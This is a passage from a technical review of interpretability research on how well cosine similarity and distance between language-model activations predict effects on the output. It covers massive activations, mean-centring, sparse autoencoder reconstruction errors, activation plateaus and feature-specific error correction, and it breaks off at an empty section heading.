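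A model can depend on its largest coordinates even when their variation from text to text hardly matters. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found up to four values in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B that were far larger than the rest, the largest about 10,000 times the median. When they set these values to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity became infinite and its average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. But fixing the values at their averages left perplexity on one standard text collection unchanged at 5.47. In a cosine, these values count as similarity between any two activations that have them.

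These massive activations occur mainly at the first token and, in some models, at punctuation and a few common words. They shrink in the last few layers, so they probably have little influence on final states taken at the end of a 256-token passage. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 inside Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the last layers of Llama-3-8B. Yet cosine distance tracked KL divergence best in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so huge activations inside a network don't necessarily make cosine misleading for its final states. They are more of a problem in middle layers, especially for first tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between first tokens and 0.62 between other tokens.

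Outliers of this kind may also be avoidable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, who changed the optimiser and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers appearing.

### What subtracting the mean can repair

Suppose four texts, P, Q, R and S, have final states with two coordinates. The first coordinate has no effect on the output. The second is the log odds of token A against token B, with values 3, 2, −2 and −3 respectively. This example omits the final normalisation to keep the arithmetic short. P and Q both favour A, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88, and the KL divergence of Q's output from P's is 0.03 nats. P and S favour opposite tokens, and the KL divergence of S's output from P's is 2.72 nats. A good measure should therefore rate P and Q as much more alike than P and S.

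| First coordinate of P, Q, R, S | Treatment | Cosine of P and Q | Cosine of P and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | None | 0.999 | 0.956 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | Subtract the mean | 1 | −1 |
| 40, 0, 0, 40 | None | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 40, 0, 0, 40 | Subtract the mean | −0.97 | 0.96 |
| 40, 0, 0, 40 | Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | −0.04 | −0.16 |

The mean vector is (20, 0) in both cases. When the first coordinate is constant, the raw cosines are in the right order but all close to 1, and subtracting the mean separates them completely. When the first coordinate varies, the raw cosines are in the wrong order, and subtracting the mean doesn't correct it because the irrelevant variation is still much larger than the variation that affects the output. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation corrects the order, but only narrowly, because the irrelevant coordinate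 now has the same weight as the relevant one.

Timkey and van Schijndel saw the same pattern when they compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance. Also dividing by the standard deviation gave the most consistent improvement. However, human ratings don't measure whether two activations have similar effects on the output, and rescaling based on variance alone cannot identify which coordinates the output depends on.

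The directions with the most variance may be the wrong ones to look at. Holmström and colleagues found that two directions held 98% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. A classifier given only those two directions did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a text was in. Classifiers given the remaining directions reached 96% to 99% accuracy in the models where variance was concentrated this way. Subtracting the mean does not change how the variance is spread across directions.

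### Averaging over a whole text

Many studies compare texts by averaging the activations of all their tokens, a step known as mean pooling, before taking the cosine. This makes the shared mean more troublesome. The average over $n$ tokens keeps $m$ in full, while the parts specific to each token partly cancel and shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Longer texts therefore end up closer to $m$, and so closer to each other. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the expected cosine for two random texts of $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens:

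$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/n_1}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n_2}} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the squared length of a token's specific part divided by the squared length of the shared mean. The formula was checked on random vectors, which have no meaning, with $\rho \approx 41$. At that value, two texts of 100 tokens have an expected cosine of 0.71. If one of them has only 30 tokens, the expected cosine drops to 0.55.

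In real models, differences in text length can affect similarity enough to obscure other findings. Mitra and Kumar compared solutions to 164 programming problems in four languages, measuring how much closer the Python solutions were to the others than the others were to each other. The ratio of text lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variance in this measure across four code models. In Mistral-7B, it explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German.

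Their interpretation is less secure than their measurements. They argue that Python's short token sequences inflate its similarity to other languages, but in their own formula a shorter text has a lower cosine with every other text, so short sequences should reduce Python's similarity. They also recommend replacing cosine with CKA, the geometric score introduced earlier, which barely depended on length for the sentence pairs. But the version they write down does not subtract the mean, so a large enough shared mean would push the score towards 1 for any two texts. The same shared mean may partly explain their CKA of 0.9997 between English and French.

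### Comparison with word associations

An output distribution covers only the next token. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden states with a broader kind of behaviour, which is how a model relates words to each other. The researchers tested eight instruction-tuned models on 5,000 English nouns in over 17.5 million trials. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a noun and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. In the free-association task, it produced five associates of its own. Two nouns counted as behaviourally similar if they drew similar patterns of responses. The researchers correlated these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' mean-centred hidden states across 500,000 pairs.

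| Compared with the cosine of hidden states | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| FastText, a set of fixed word vectors | 0.20 |
| Hidden-state cosines in the other seven models | 0.74 |

These are averages over models, layers and ways of prompting. The forced-choice figure corresponds to 18% of the variance, which is within the range that Mudarisov and colleagues found for next-token predictions. A model's cosines agree much better with other models' cosines than with that model's own choices, although the consensus of seven models averages over many layers and should be much less noisy than counts of choices.

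The gap between the two tasks also shows how much the correlation depends on the measure of behaviour. Both comparisons use the same hidden states, but in free association a noun's responses are spread thinly over a huge vocabulary, so two related nouns may share few of them. Schiekiera and colleagues think this sparsity explains the lower correlation. If so, 0.18 is a poor estimate of how closely cosine similarity follows what the model does with a word, and even 0.43 may be somewhat low. The forced-choice correlation also varied with the prompt. It was 0.46 when the researchers took hidden states from prompts resembling the task, and 0.35 when they averaged each noun's states over 50 ordinary sentences.

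Subtracting the mean made the cosines easier to predict in a separate test. The researchers predicted the cosines for unseen nouns from the behavioural data, two sets of word vectors and the other models. The predictions explained 59% of the variance in cosines with the mean subtracted, and 50% in raw ones. Forced-choice behaviour added only 2.2 percentage points to what the other predictors explained with the mean subtracted, and 0.4 points without subtracting it.

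All of these comparisons are correlational. A model's hidden states for two nouns could be separated by a small angle, and the model could treat the nouns as related, without the angle affecting its choices. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest altering the hidden states directly and checking whether the model's choices shift as expected from the geometry.

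## Sparse autoencoder reconstructions at a matched distance

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers routinely patch these reconstructions into a model in place of the original activations, though the reconstructions are never exact. As with any altered activation, a high cosine similarity to the original is a poor guide to the effect on the output, so it is more useful to test whether two errors of the same size degrade the output equally.

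### What an SAE learns to preserve

The standard design, as Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, sets it out, has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D f + b_D .$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training minimises

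$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term of the SAE's training loss is the squared Euclidean distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty that keeps most feature strengths at zero. TopK SAEs omit the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

Training SAEs on this objective takes little compute, because one can run the language model once, store and shuffle its activations, and train many SAEs on them without running the later layers. Squared distance and cosine are natural ways to report the error because they don't require running the later layers either. But the objective doesn't measure how the error affects the model's output.

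Suppose an activation is the sum of three features with strengths 10, 6 and 2, whose directions are orthogonal and have length 1. For a feature of true strength $s$, the encoder's optimal output $f$ minimises the squared error plus a sparsity penalty, $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$. This gives $f = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 4$, the strengths become 8, 4 and 0, and the cosine between the activation and its reconstruction is 0.98. But if the log odds of token A against token B are twice the third feature's strength, they fall from 4 to 0, and the probability of A falls from 0.98 to 0.5. The penalty shrinks the two strong features and removes the weak one, regardless of how the model uses it. Scaling up the reconstruction can undo some of the shrinkage but can't restore the third feature.

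Researchers do check the output as well. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports the relative error $\|x-\hat x\|/\|x\|$ beside a score called loss recovered. The loss here is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered compares the reconstruction with the much cruder step of setting the activation to zero:

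$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}} .$$

This score can make an SAE look better than it is. If the original loss is 3.14, zeroing the activation raises it to 10, and the reconstruction raises it to 3.28, the score is 98%, even though the reconstruction has increased the model's perplexity by 15%. The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so a reconstruction could rearrange the other probabilities without changing the loss, though this would change the KL divergence.

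### Gurnee's comparison with random vectors

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether distance was a good stand-in for the effect on the output. Gurnee used GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, and public SAEs with 32 features per coordinate. The model ran on 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens in total. Gurnee replaced the activation at every token with its SAE reconstruction, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the original output distribution and the new one.

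Gurnee compared each reconstruction with a random vector that had either the same distance from the original activation or the same cosine similarity to it. In high dimensions these two baselines are similar but not identical. For example, a reconstruction with a cosine of 0.9 to the original and 0.9 times its norm is at a distance of 0.44 times the original's norm. A random step of that length is nearly orthogonal to the activation, so it leads to a vector with a cosine of 0.92 and 1.09 times the norm. The reconstruction and the random vector are about equally good substitutes if judged only by distance and cosine.

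In the residual stream, sparse autoencoder reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence, depending on the layer, as random substitutes at the same distance from the original activations. They also increased the loss two to four times as much. KL values were higher across the whole distribution, so a few extreme tokens can't account for the difference in the averages. Gurnee also checked whether the reconstructions' smaller norms caused the difference and concluded that they did not.

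For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and the change in norm accounted for more of it. These SAEs replace what one layer adds to the residual stream, whereas a residual-stream SAE replaces the sum of everything computed so far. That difference alone would make the absolute effect smaller, but it doesn't obviously explain the smaller ratio, since the random substitutes went into the same place.

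When every activation in a sequence is replaced, SAE reconstructions might change the output more than random substitutes because an SAE makes similar errors on neighbouring tokens. These errors would add up when attention combines them, while independent random errors would partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced only the activation at token 32, in 16,000 contexts, and tracked the output over the next 16 tokens. All the divergences fell, but the reconstruction's was still more than twice the random substitute's at tokens 32 and 33, except at token 33 for layer 11. The gap can therefore occur without errors accumulating across tokens.

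Results for individual tokens vary widely around the averages. For individual tokens at position 48, Gurnee drew 500 random vectors at the matched distance in layer 6 and compared their KL divergences with that of the reconstruction. Many reconstructions had KL divergences near the middle of the random values, but many others had far higher ones. Token frequency didn't predict which reconstructions were worse. The best predictor was the size of the gap for the same token at other layers, so some tokens in some contexts seem to be persistently hard for these SAEs.

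### Missing features or unfair noise

One explanation is that the SAE drops features the model needs, as in the three-feature example. Gurnee leaned toward this explanation and suspected that the sparsity penalty discourages features that are active on many tokens. A random error changes every feature slightly, which may disrupt the model less than losing some features entirely while the rest stay accurate.

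Another explanation is that isotropic noise is too weak a comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In Qwen3-8B, for example, two directions held 98% of the variance. Isotropic noise is spread evenly across all directions, and most of it probably falls in ones that have little effect on later layers. On this view, the reconstructions are not unusual and seem bad only because they are compared with random vectors.

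A commenter on Gurnee's results proposed a reading more favourable to the SAE, in which it has found the model's real features but gets their strengths slightly wrong. Its error would then lie along the directions that most affect later layers. Gurnee thought the true story was more complicated, because if this reading were right, nearly every reconstruction should do more damage than nearly all random vectors at the same distance, and the test with 500 vectors did not show that.

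Another commenter attempted a partial replication on the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, matching the cosine instead of the distance. In the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, the result was reversed, with a KL divergence of about 2.6 nats for the random substitutes and 0.46 for the reconstruction. This is weak evidence about the residual stream, because that layer is unusually fragile and the reconstruction's cosine there was low. The commenter suggested that SAE reconstructions might change the output less than random noise does when the cosine is low, and more when it is high. If so, the same SAE could look good or bad depending on how large its errors are.

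### Noise that resembles real activations

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the second explanation with more realistic noise. They moved each activation along the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. They also tried the difference between two random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which makes the noise larger in directions where activations vary more. In both cases, the step was as long as the SAE's error.

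Earlier work had moved each activation towards another real one. A step from $x$ towards $x'$ goes along $x' - x$, so it also subtracts part of $x$. Lee and Heimersheim found that such steps changed the output more than steps along the difference between two unrelated activations. Since an SAE's error need not involve subtracting the original activation, they left that component out of their baselines.

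Lee and Heimersheim first confirmed Gurnee's result with isotropic noise. With the realistic noise, the gap mostly closed. In layer 6, SAEs of varying sparsity had nearly the same average KL divergence as noise with matched covariance. In other layers the two were generally closer than before, but the results varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why. They plotted these comparisons but did not report what percentage of the gap the new baselines removed. Some later summaries go further. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) wrote in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect disappears, which is about right for layer 6 but too strong for the model as a whole.

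The new baselines don't rule out missing features either. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a sum of features with altered strengths:

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big(f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\big)\,d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Removing a feature is a change of this kind, so realistic noise could do as much harm as an omission. The match in layer 6 shows that the SAE's errors are about as harmful, on average, as ordinary variation of the same length. It does not identify what the errors are made of.

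The correction makes the problem worse for cosine similarity, because the problem is no longer limited to SAEs, a possibility Gurnee's result had left open. Lee and Heimersheim show that two kinds of noise, neither from an SAE, have quite different effects on the output at the same distance. Predicting the effect from a distance or a cosine therefore also requires knowing which directions the error favours.

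*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) used reconstructions as starting points for further perturbations. The reconstructions mostly behaved like real activations, with a small systematic shift. For example, both had activation plateaus (regions where small changes barely alter the output). This fits the view that the reconstruction errors are fairly ordinary, but the experiment was at an early layer and mainly measured distances in the final layer instead of output probabilities.

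### Splitting the error in two

Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE error vector $x - \hat x$ from the activation $x$, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error on held-out activations, depending on the SAE. Pure noise would have been unpredictable, so this result suggests that SAEs consistently fail to learn some whole regions of the activation space.

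Shrinkage explains only part of this. Reconstructions in Gemma Scope, the public SAE collection for Gemma 2, had norms about 10% below those of the original activations. If the map had predicted only this shrinkage, its predictions would have had a cosine near 1 with the activation, but the cosine was around 0.5.

The linearly predictable part and the remainder seem to be different kinds of error. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as SAEs grew wider at a fixed sparsity, while the remainder stayed roughly constant. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE trained on the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were harder to interpret.

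The two parts of the error had much more similar effects on the output. Engels and colleagues added one part at a time back to the reconstruction, in layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and measured how much of the lost cross-entropy each addition recovered. Each part recovered roughly the share expected from its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. Distance was therefore a fairly good guide to effect here, even though the two parts differ in structure. But both parts come from the same SAE's errors, and the comparison averages over many tokens, so it doesn't show that an isotropic vector of equal length would increase cross-entropy by the same amount, or that size predicts the effect on a single token.

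Even a modest reconstruction error can account for much of a model's computation. Researchers who trace which features contribute to a model's answer have to include this error as an extra "error node", and Karvonen notes that it is often among the most important contributors. What the model computes from the error node remains unexplained.

### Training on the output

If distance is a poor training target, one can train the SAE on the model's output instead. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) does this in GPT-2 small. The end-to-end SAE passes its reconstruction through the rest of the frozen model, and training minimises the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original one, plus a sparsity penalty. The loss has no term for similarity to the original activation. A second version also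 penalises squared distance from the original activations in later layers, but not at the SAE's own layer.

These are five of their SAEs for layer 6:

| SAE | Active features per token | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| Standard | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

With about 40 active features, the end-to-end SAE increases the loss by less than half as much as the standard one. To reach the same loss, the standard SAE needs two and a half times as many active features. A standard SAE evidently uses some of its limited number of active features to represent structure that barely affects the predictions. Braun and colleagues found one such direction that the standard SAE reproduced faithfully but the end-to-end version with later layers did not.

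The two SAEs in the second and fourth rows raise the loss by almost exactly the same amount, yet the end-to-end one has much larger squared errors in every later layer. With its reconstruction, the model reaches a similar output through different intermediate states. That is a risk if the aim is to explain what the model normally does, so Braun and colleagues added the penalty on later layers. The penalty brought the later activations about as close to the originals as a standard SAE does, and it made the features more reproducible. Without it, two end-to-end SAEs with different random starting weights learned quite different features, so many different dictionaries can apparently produce the same outputs.

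Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors of these SAEs. For end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low until the perturbation was about 50 units long, then rose steeply. Two real activations in that layer are 82 units apart on average. A long error in a direction that has little effect on the output can change it less than a short error in another direction. They were more surprised to find that adding individual features of end-to-end SAEs to an activation changed the output less than adding those of standard SAEs. They suspected that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, which would make them more like isotropic noise.

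### Cheaper repairs

Running the language model while training the SAE takes a lot of compute. Karvonen left this to the end, training on squared distance as usual and then fine-tuning on a mixture of squared distance and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this closed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss between the reconstruction and the original activation, and mostly matched full end-to-end training. It did worse on the sparsest Gemma SAE, which had only 20 active features. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave virtually the same loss but much worse squared error, so the output only weakly constrains where the reconstruction lies.

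Other repairs also worked, and combining them added little. A small linear correction to the finished reconstruction gave about 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning. This correction receives only the reconstruction, so it can't recover features that are entirely missing from it. Some of the damage must therefore come from information that the reconstruction preserves in a form the model uses poorly. But fine-tuning still leaves at least half of the loss gap, and missing features may well account for much of what remains.

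*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and trains small changes to the language model's weights around it. If those changes are only in layers after the SAE, the output improves even though the reconstruction and its cosine similarity with the original stay the same. Karvonen found this version less effective than fine-tuning the SAE, and another drawback is that the model being studied is no longer the original.

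A reconstruction can preserve the information in an activation and still change the model's output, because the weights that process it are fixed. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs so that a linear classifier fitted to the reconstructions gives similar answers to one fitted to the original activations. Its guarantee covers classifiers fitted separately to the reconstructions and the originals, but explicitly excludes the model's own later layers, which were trained on the originals.

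A smaller effect on the output doesn't necessarily make an SAE more useful for interpretation. On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen's fine-tuning improved some scores and lowered others. SAEs trained end to end from the start did noticeably worse on several tests than SAEs with similar loss. Some of these results may be artefacts of the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, at their standard settings. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs did worse on both. Their low scores on RAVEL, which tests whether one can change a single fact about a city without changing others, are harder to dismiss, although Chanin found the remaining measures noisier than researchers had assumed.

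## How far an activation can turn before the output changes

One can turn an activation gradually away from its starting point and record the output at each angle. In language models, the output often hardly changes at first and then changes abruptly. If cosine similarity determined the effect, equal turns would change the output equally, regardless of their starting point or direction.

### Flat regions around real activations

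In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 small on ten-token texts, took the last token's activation after the first layer, and turned it towards random directions without changing its norm. The KL divergence from the original output barely changed until the angle reached about 40° (a cosine of 0.77). They call this flat region an activation plateau. When they started instead from a random vector with the statistics of real activations, the output began to change right away. Giglemiani and colleagues later found that activations assembled from SAE features also lacked plateaus like those around real activations.

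Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, warned that the explanation might be trivial, because GPT-2 could behave oddly on vectors it never produces. Heimersheim and a co-author also reported that turning an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than turning it in a random direction. Heimersheim is now less confident in that result, because the baseline problem that Lee and Heimersheim found may explain much of it.

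In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last-token activations of pairs of prompts after the first layer, blended each pair in 50 different proportions, and patched each blend into the first prompt's run. Then they measured how far the final activation had moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, as the blend shifted from "The house at the end of the street was very" to "The house at the end of the street was in", the final activation barely moved, then jumped sharply, then barely moved again. The difference in logits between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. Between a sentence ending in "a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "a cloud of dust", the final activation moved at a nearly steady rate.

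Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one. They plot the change as a fraction of each pair's total, so a steady curve can still mean a small change overall.

These regions seem to come from training. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the curves were nearly straight in untrained models, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. For OLMo-7B, Janiak and colleagues also mapped the plane through three real activations, colouring each point by how similar its output was to the outputs of those three. The map was a smooth gradient before training and had solid patches with sharp borders afterwards. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

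### How an edge separates angle from effect

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the jump in GPT-2 Large. When they held the output of every attention block at its average along the path, the curves hardly changed. Doing the same to the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves, but it had been fine-tuned from an ordinary model and could have inherited them. The plateaus became flatter and the edge sharper with more layers between the patch and the measurement. The MLPs were most sensitive to changes in their input at the edge.

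A small shift toward the nearer of two activations in each layer is enough to produce a sharp boundary between them after several layers. Suppose the two activations are 90° apart, and let $t$ be a point's position on the path between them, from 0 to 1. Suppose each layer moves the point from $t$ to $3t^2 - 2t^3$, which is slightly closer to the nearer end.

| Angle from the first activation | Position at the start | After one layer | After five layers |
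|---|---|---|---|
| 36° | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 54° | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

Turning the first activation by 36°, to a cosine of 0.81 with its original direction, produces only 3% of the total change in the output. The next 18° produce 94%, even though the activations at 36° and 54° have a cosine of 0.95 with each other. The pair with the higher cosine differs far more in its effect on the output, so no rule that predicts a smaller difference from a higher cosine can be right for both pairs.

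### Turning by the same angle in different directions

The effect also depends on which way the activation turns. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured this with a norm-preserving rotation. To turn an activation $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction $d$, they compute

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; a + \sin\alpha\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|},$$

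where $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ orthogonal to $a$. The result has the same norm as $a$ and a cosine of exactly $\cos\alpha$ with it. Its Euclidean distance from $a$ is $2\|a\|\sin(\alpha/2)$, which also doesn't depend on $d$. If two rotations by the same angle have different effects, neither the cosine nor the distance can explain the difference.

Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 30 web texts of five tokens each, which they call anchors, and rotated the last token's activation at layer 2. They patched in the rotated activation, ran the rest of the model, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer had moved. They chose layers this far apart because plateaus are more pronounced across more layers, and avoided the last layer because it behaves atypically. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median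 movement over the 30 anchors exceeds a threshold.

They first tried one threshold for all directions but had to abandon it, because some directions never reached it and others passed it after a very small turn. Measured as KL divergence, the response of the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times that of the least responsive one. That figure comes from a footnote about the method, which doesn't break it down by angle or type of direction, so it is best treated as a rough indication of the range. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. This makes the angles comparable within a pair but not between pairs.

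Ferreira da Silva reported in a forum comment that turning Qwen3's activations about 20° along an English-to-Mandarin direction, a cosine similarity of 0.94, made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin. GPT-2 small's output barely changed when its activations were turned twice as far towards random directions, although the two models are very different.

The response also varies a lot between texts, which the medians don't show. For two directions in Gemma, one for wealth and one for gender, the response was larger than the typical response to a random direction in at least 63% of the anchors at every angle. Up to 37% of the anchors may not have followed this pattern at some angles. Knowing the angle and the direction is therefore not enough to be sure of the effect on a single text.

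### Pure directions and mixtures

The wealth and gender directions are contrastive directions. Like Aparin and Gaintseva's concept directions, they come from pairs of contrasting texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had 33 contrastive directions, covering concepts, natural languages and programming languages, and wanted to know whether the model responds more readily to them than to mixtures of them.

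Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two orthogonal unit directions, both orthogonal to the activation, and let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be their plateau-breaking angles. A mixture of the two is $\cos\varphi\, d_1 + \sin\varphi\, d_2$, where $\varphi$ sets the proportions. They measured the plateau-breaking angle $\alpha$ for many mixtures and fitted an exponent $p$ to

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

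Take two equally sensitive directions, so that $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$. With $p = 2$, the equation reduces to $\sin\alpha = \sin\alpha_1$ for every mixture, because $\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1$. Mixtures then break the plateau at the same angle as the pure directions, and neither direction has a special status. With $p$ above 2, a mixture has to turn further, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the pure directions privileged. For an even mixture, $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ are both $1/\sqrt2$, which gives

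$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}.$$

The wealth and gender pair had $p = 2.4$, which means an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a sine about 6% larger than either direction alone to break the plateau. If each pure direction breaks it at 40°, the mixture breaks it at 43°. As $p$ grows without limit, the required sine approaches $\sqrt2$ times that of a pure direction, or 41% more. In that limit, the mixture breaks the plateau only when one of its two parts would have done so alone.

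The table below shows the results for different types of direction in Gemma-2-9B. MELBO directions come from a search for the directions that most change later activations. Principal components (PCA directions) are the directions along which activations vary most. The last column gives the result of applying the formula above to the median $p$.

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Median $p$ | Extra sine for an even mixture |
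|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE features | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The random differences are the strictest control. Like the contrastive directions, each is an average of 30 differences between real activations, but the prompts in each pair are unrelated. Their exponent of 2.05 is good evidence that the contrastive result depends on the shared concept rather than on how activations vary in general. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker because their interval only just excludes 2.

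Contrastive directions had exponents $p$ of about 2.3 across six models from different families. The result also held at other layers, with other source texts, and when the response was measured as cosine distance at the second-to-last layer or KL divergence at the output. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

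The exponent does not measure how sensitive a direction is, because the fit divides each direction's response by its own plateau-breaking angle. *Finding features in transformers*, an earlier post, found that SAE features needed much larger perturbations than contrastive directions to produce a strong response, yet SAE features have an exponent above 2. Differences in sensitivity can easily outweigh the privilege. With $p = 2.4$, if the sine of one direction's plateau-breaking angle is 12% smaller than the other's, their even mixture breaks the plateau at a smaller angle than the less sensitive direction does.

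The advantage over a typical random direction could be larger than 6%, because a random direction mixes many features. If the same formula held for an even mixture of $n$ equally sensitive directions, the ratio of sines would be $n^{1/2-1/p}$. With 100 directions and $p = 2.4$, the advantage would be 47%. This is an extrapolation, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the formula only to pairs.

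### The error-correction hypothesis

A theory about how models store features motivated these experiments. Many researchers think language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be orthogonal, so each active feature adds a little to others that should be off. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model computing with features in superposition has to suppress this interference, or the errors would build up.

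A plateau could occur if later layers suppress small changes to features. A random perturbation adds a small amount to thousands of features, and if each amount is below some threshold, the later layers remove nearly all of the perturbation. A perturbation of the same size along one feature is concentrated in that feature, so it passes the threshold sooner. A mixture of two features should fall in between, as an exponent above 2 describes. An exponent of exactly 2 would not be enough, because a response of that form can favour at most as many independent directions as the model has dimensions, and superposition assumes more features than that.

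Since nobody knows a language model's true features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the method on a toy network whose features are known. It has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from between 4,096 and 16,384 features. Along the true features, the exponent $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the direction rotated away from them. In one example, perturbations along two of the features broke the plateau at sizes of 4.1 to 4.3, those along an even mixture of the two at 4.7, and those along random directions at 5.9. At a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, the exponent was only 2.3 to 2.6. Contrastive directions in language models might therefore have exponents near 2.3 because they match the model's features imperfectly. The toy network is very different from a language model, though. It has two layers, an unusual activation function, and weights that are random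 apart from two scaling factors.

Other studies have found that later layers can undo changes to activations, which is consistent with error correction in a broad sense. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved activations off their usual path and found that they tended to return, more reliably from the middle layers than from the first. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025) reports that layers counteract part of the preceding layer's output in five of seven model families. Neither result shows that the correction treats feature directions differently from other directions.

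Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider explanations that don't involve feature-specific correction. Plateaus could reflect a general robustness that models acquire in training. Or real activations might lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, with later layers moving activations that fall off the surface back to it. Under either explanation, the exponents would still show that models respond differently to some directions, but not why.

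### Barriers between real activations

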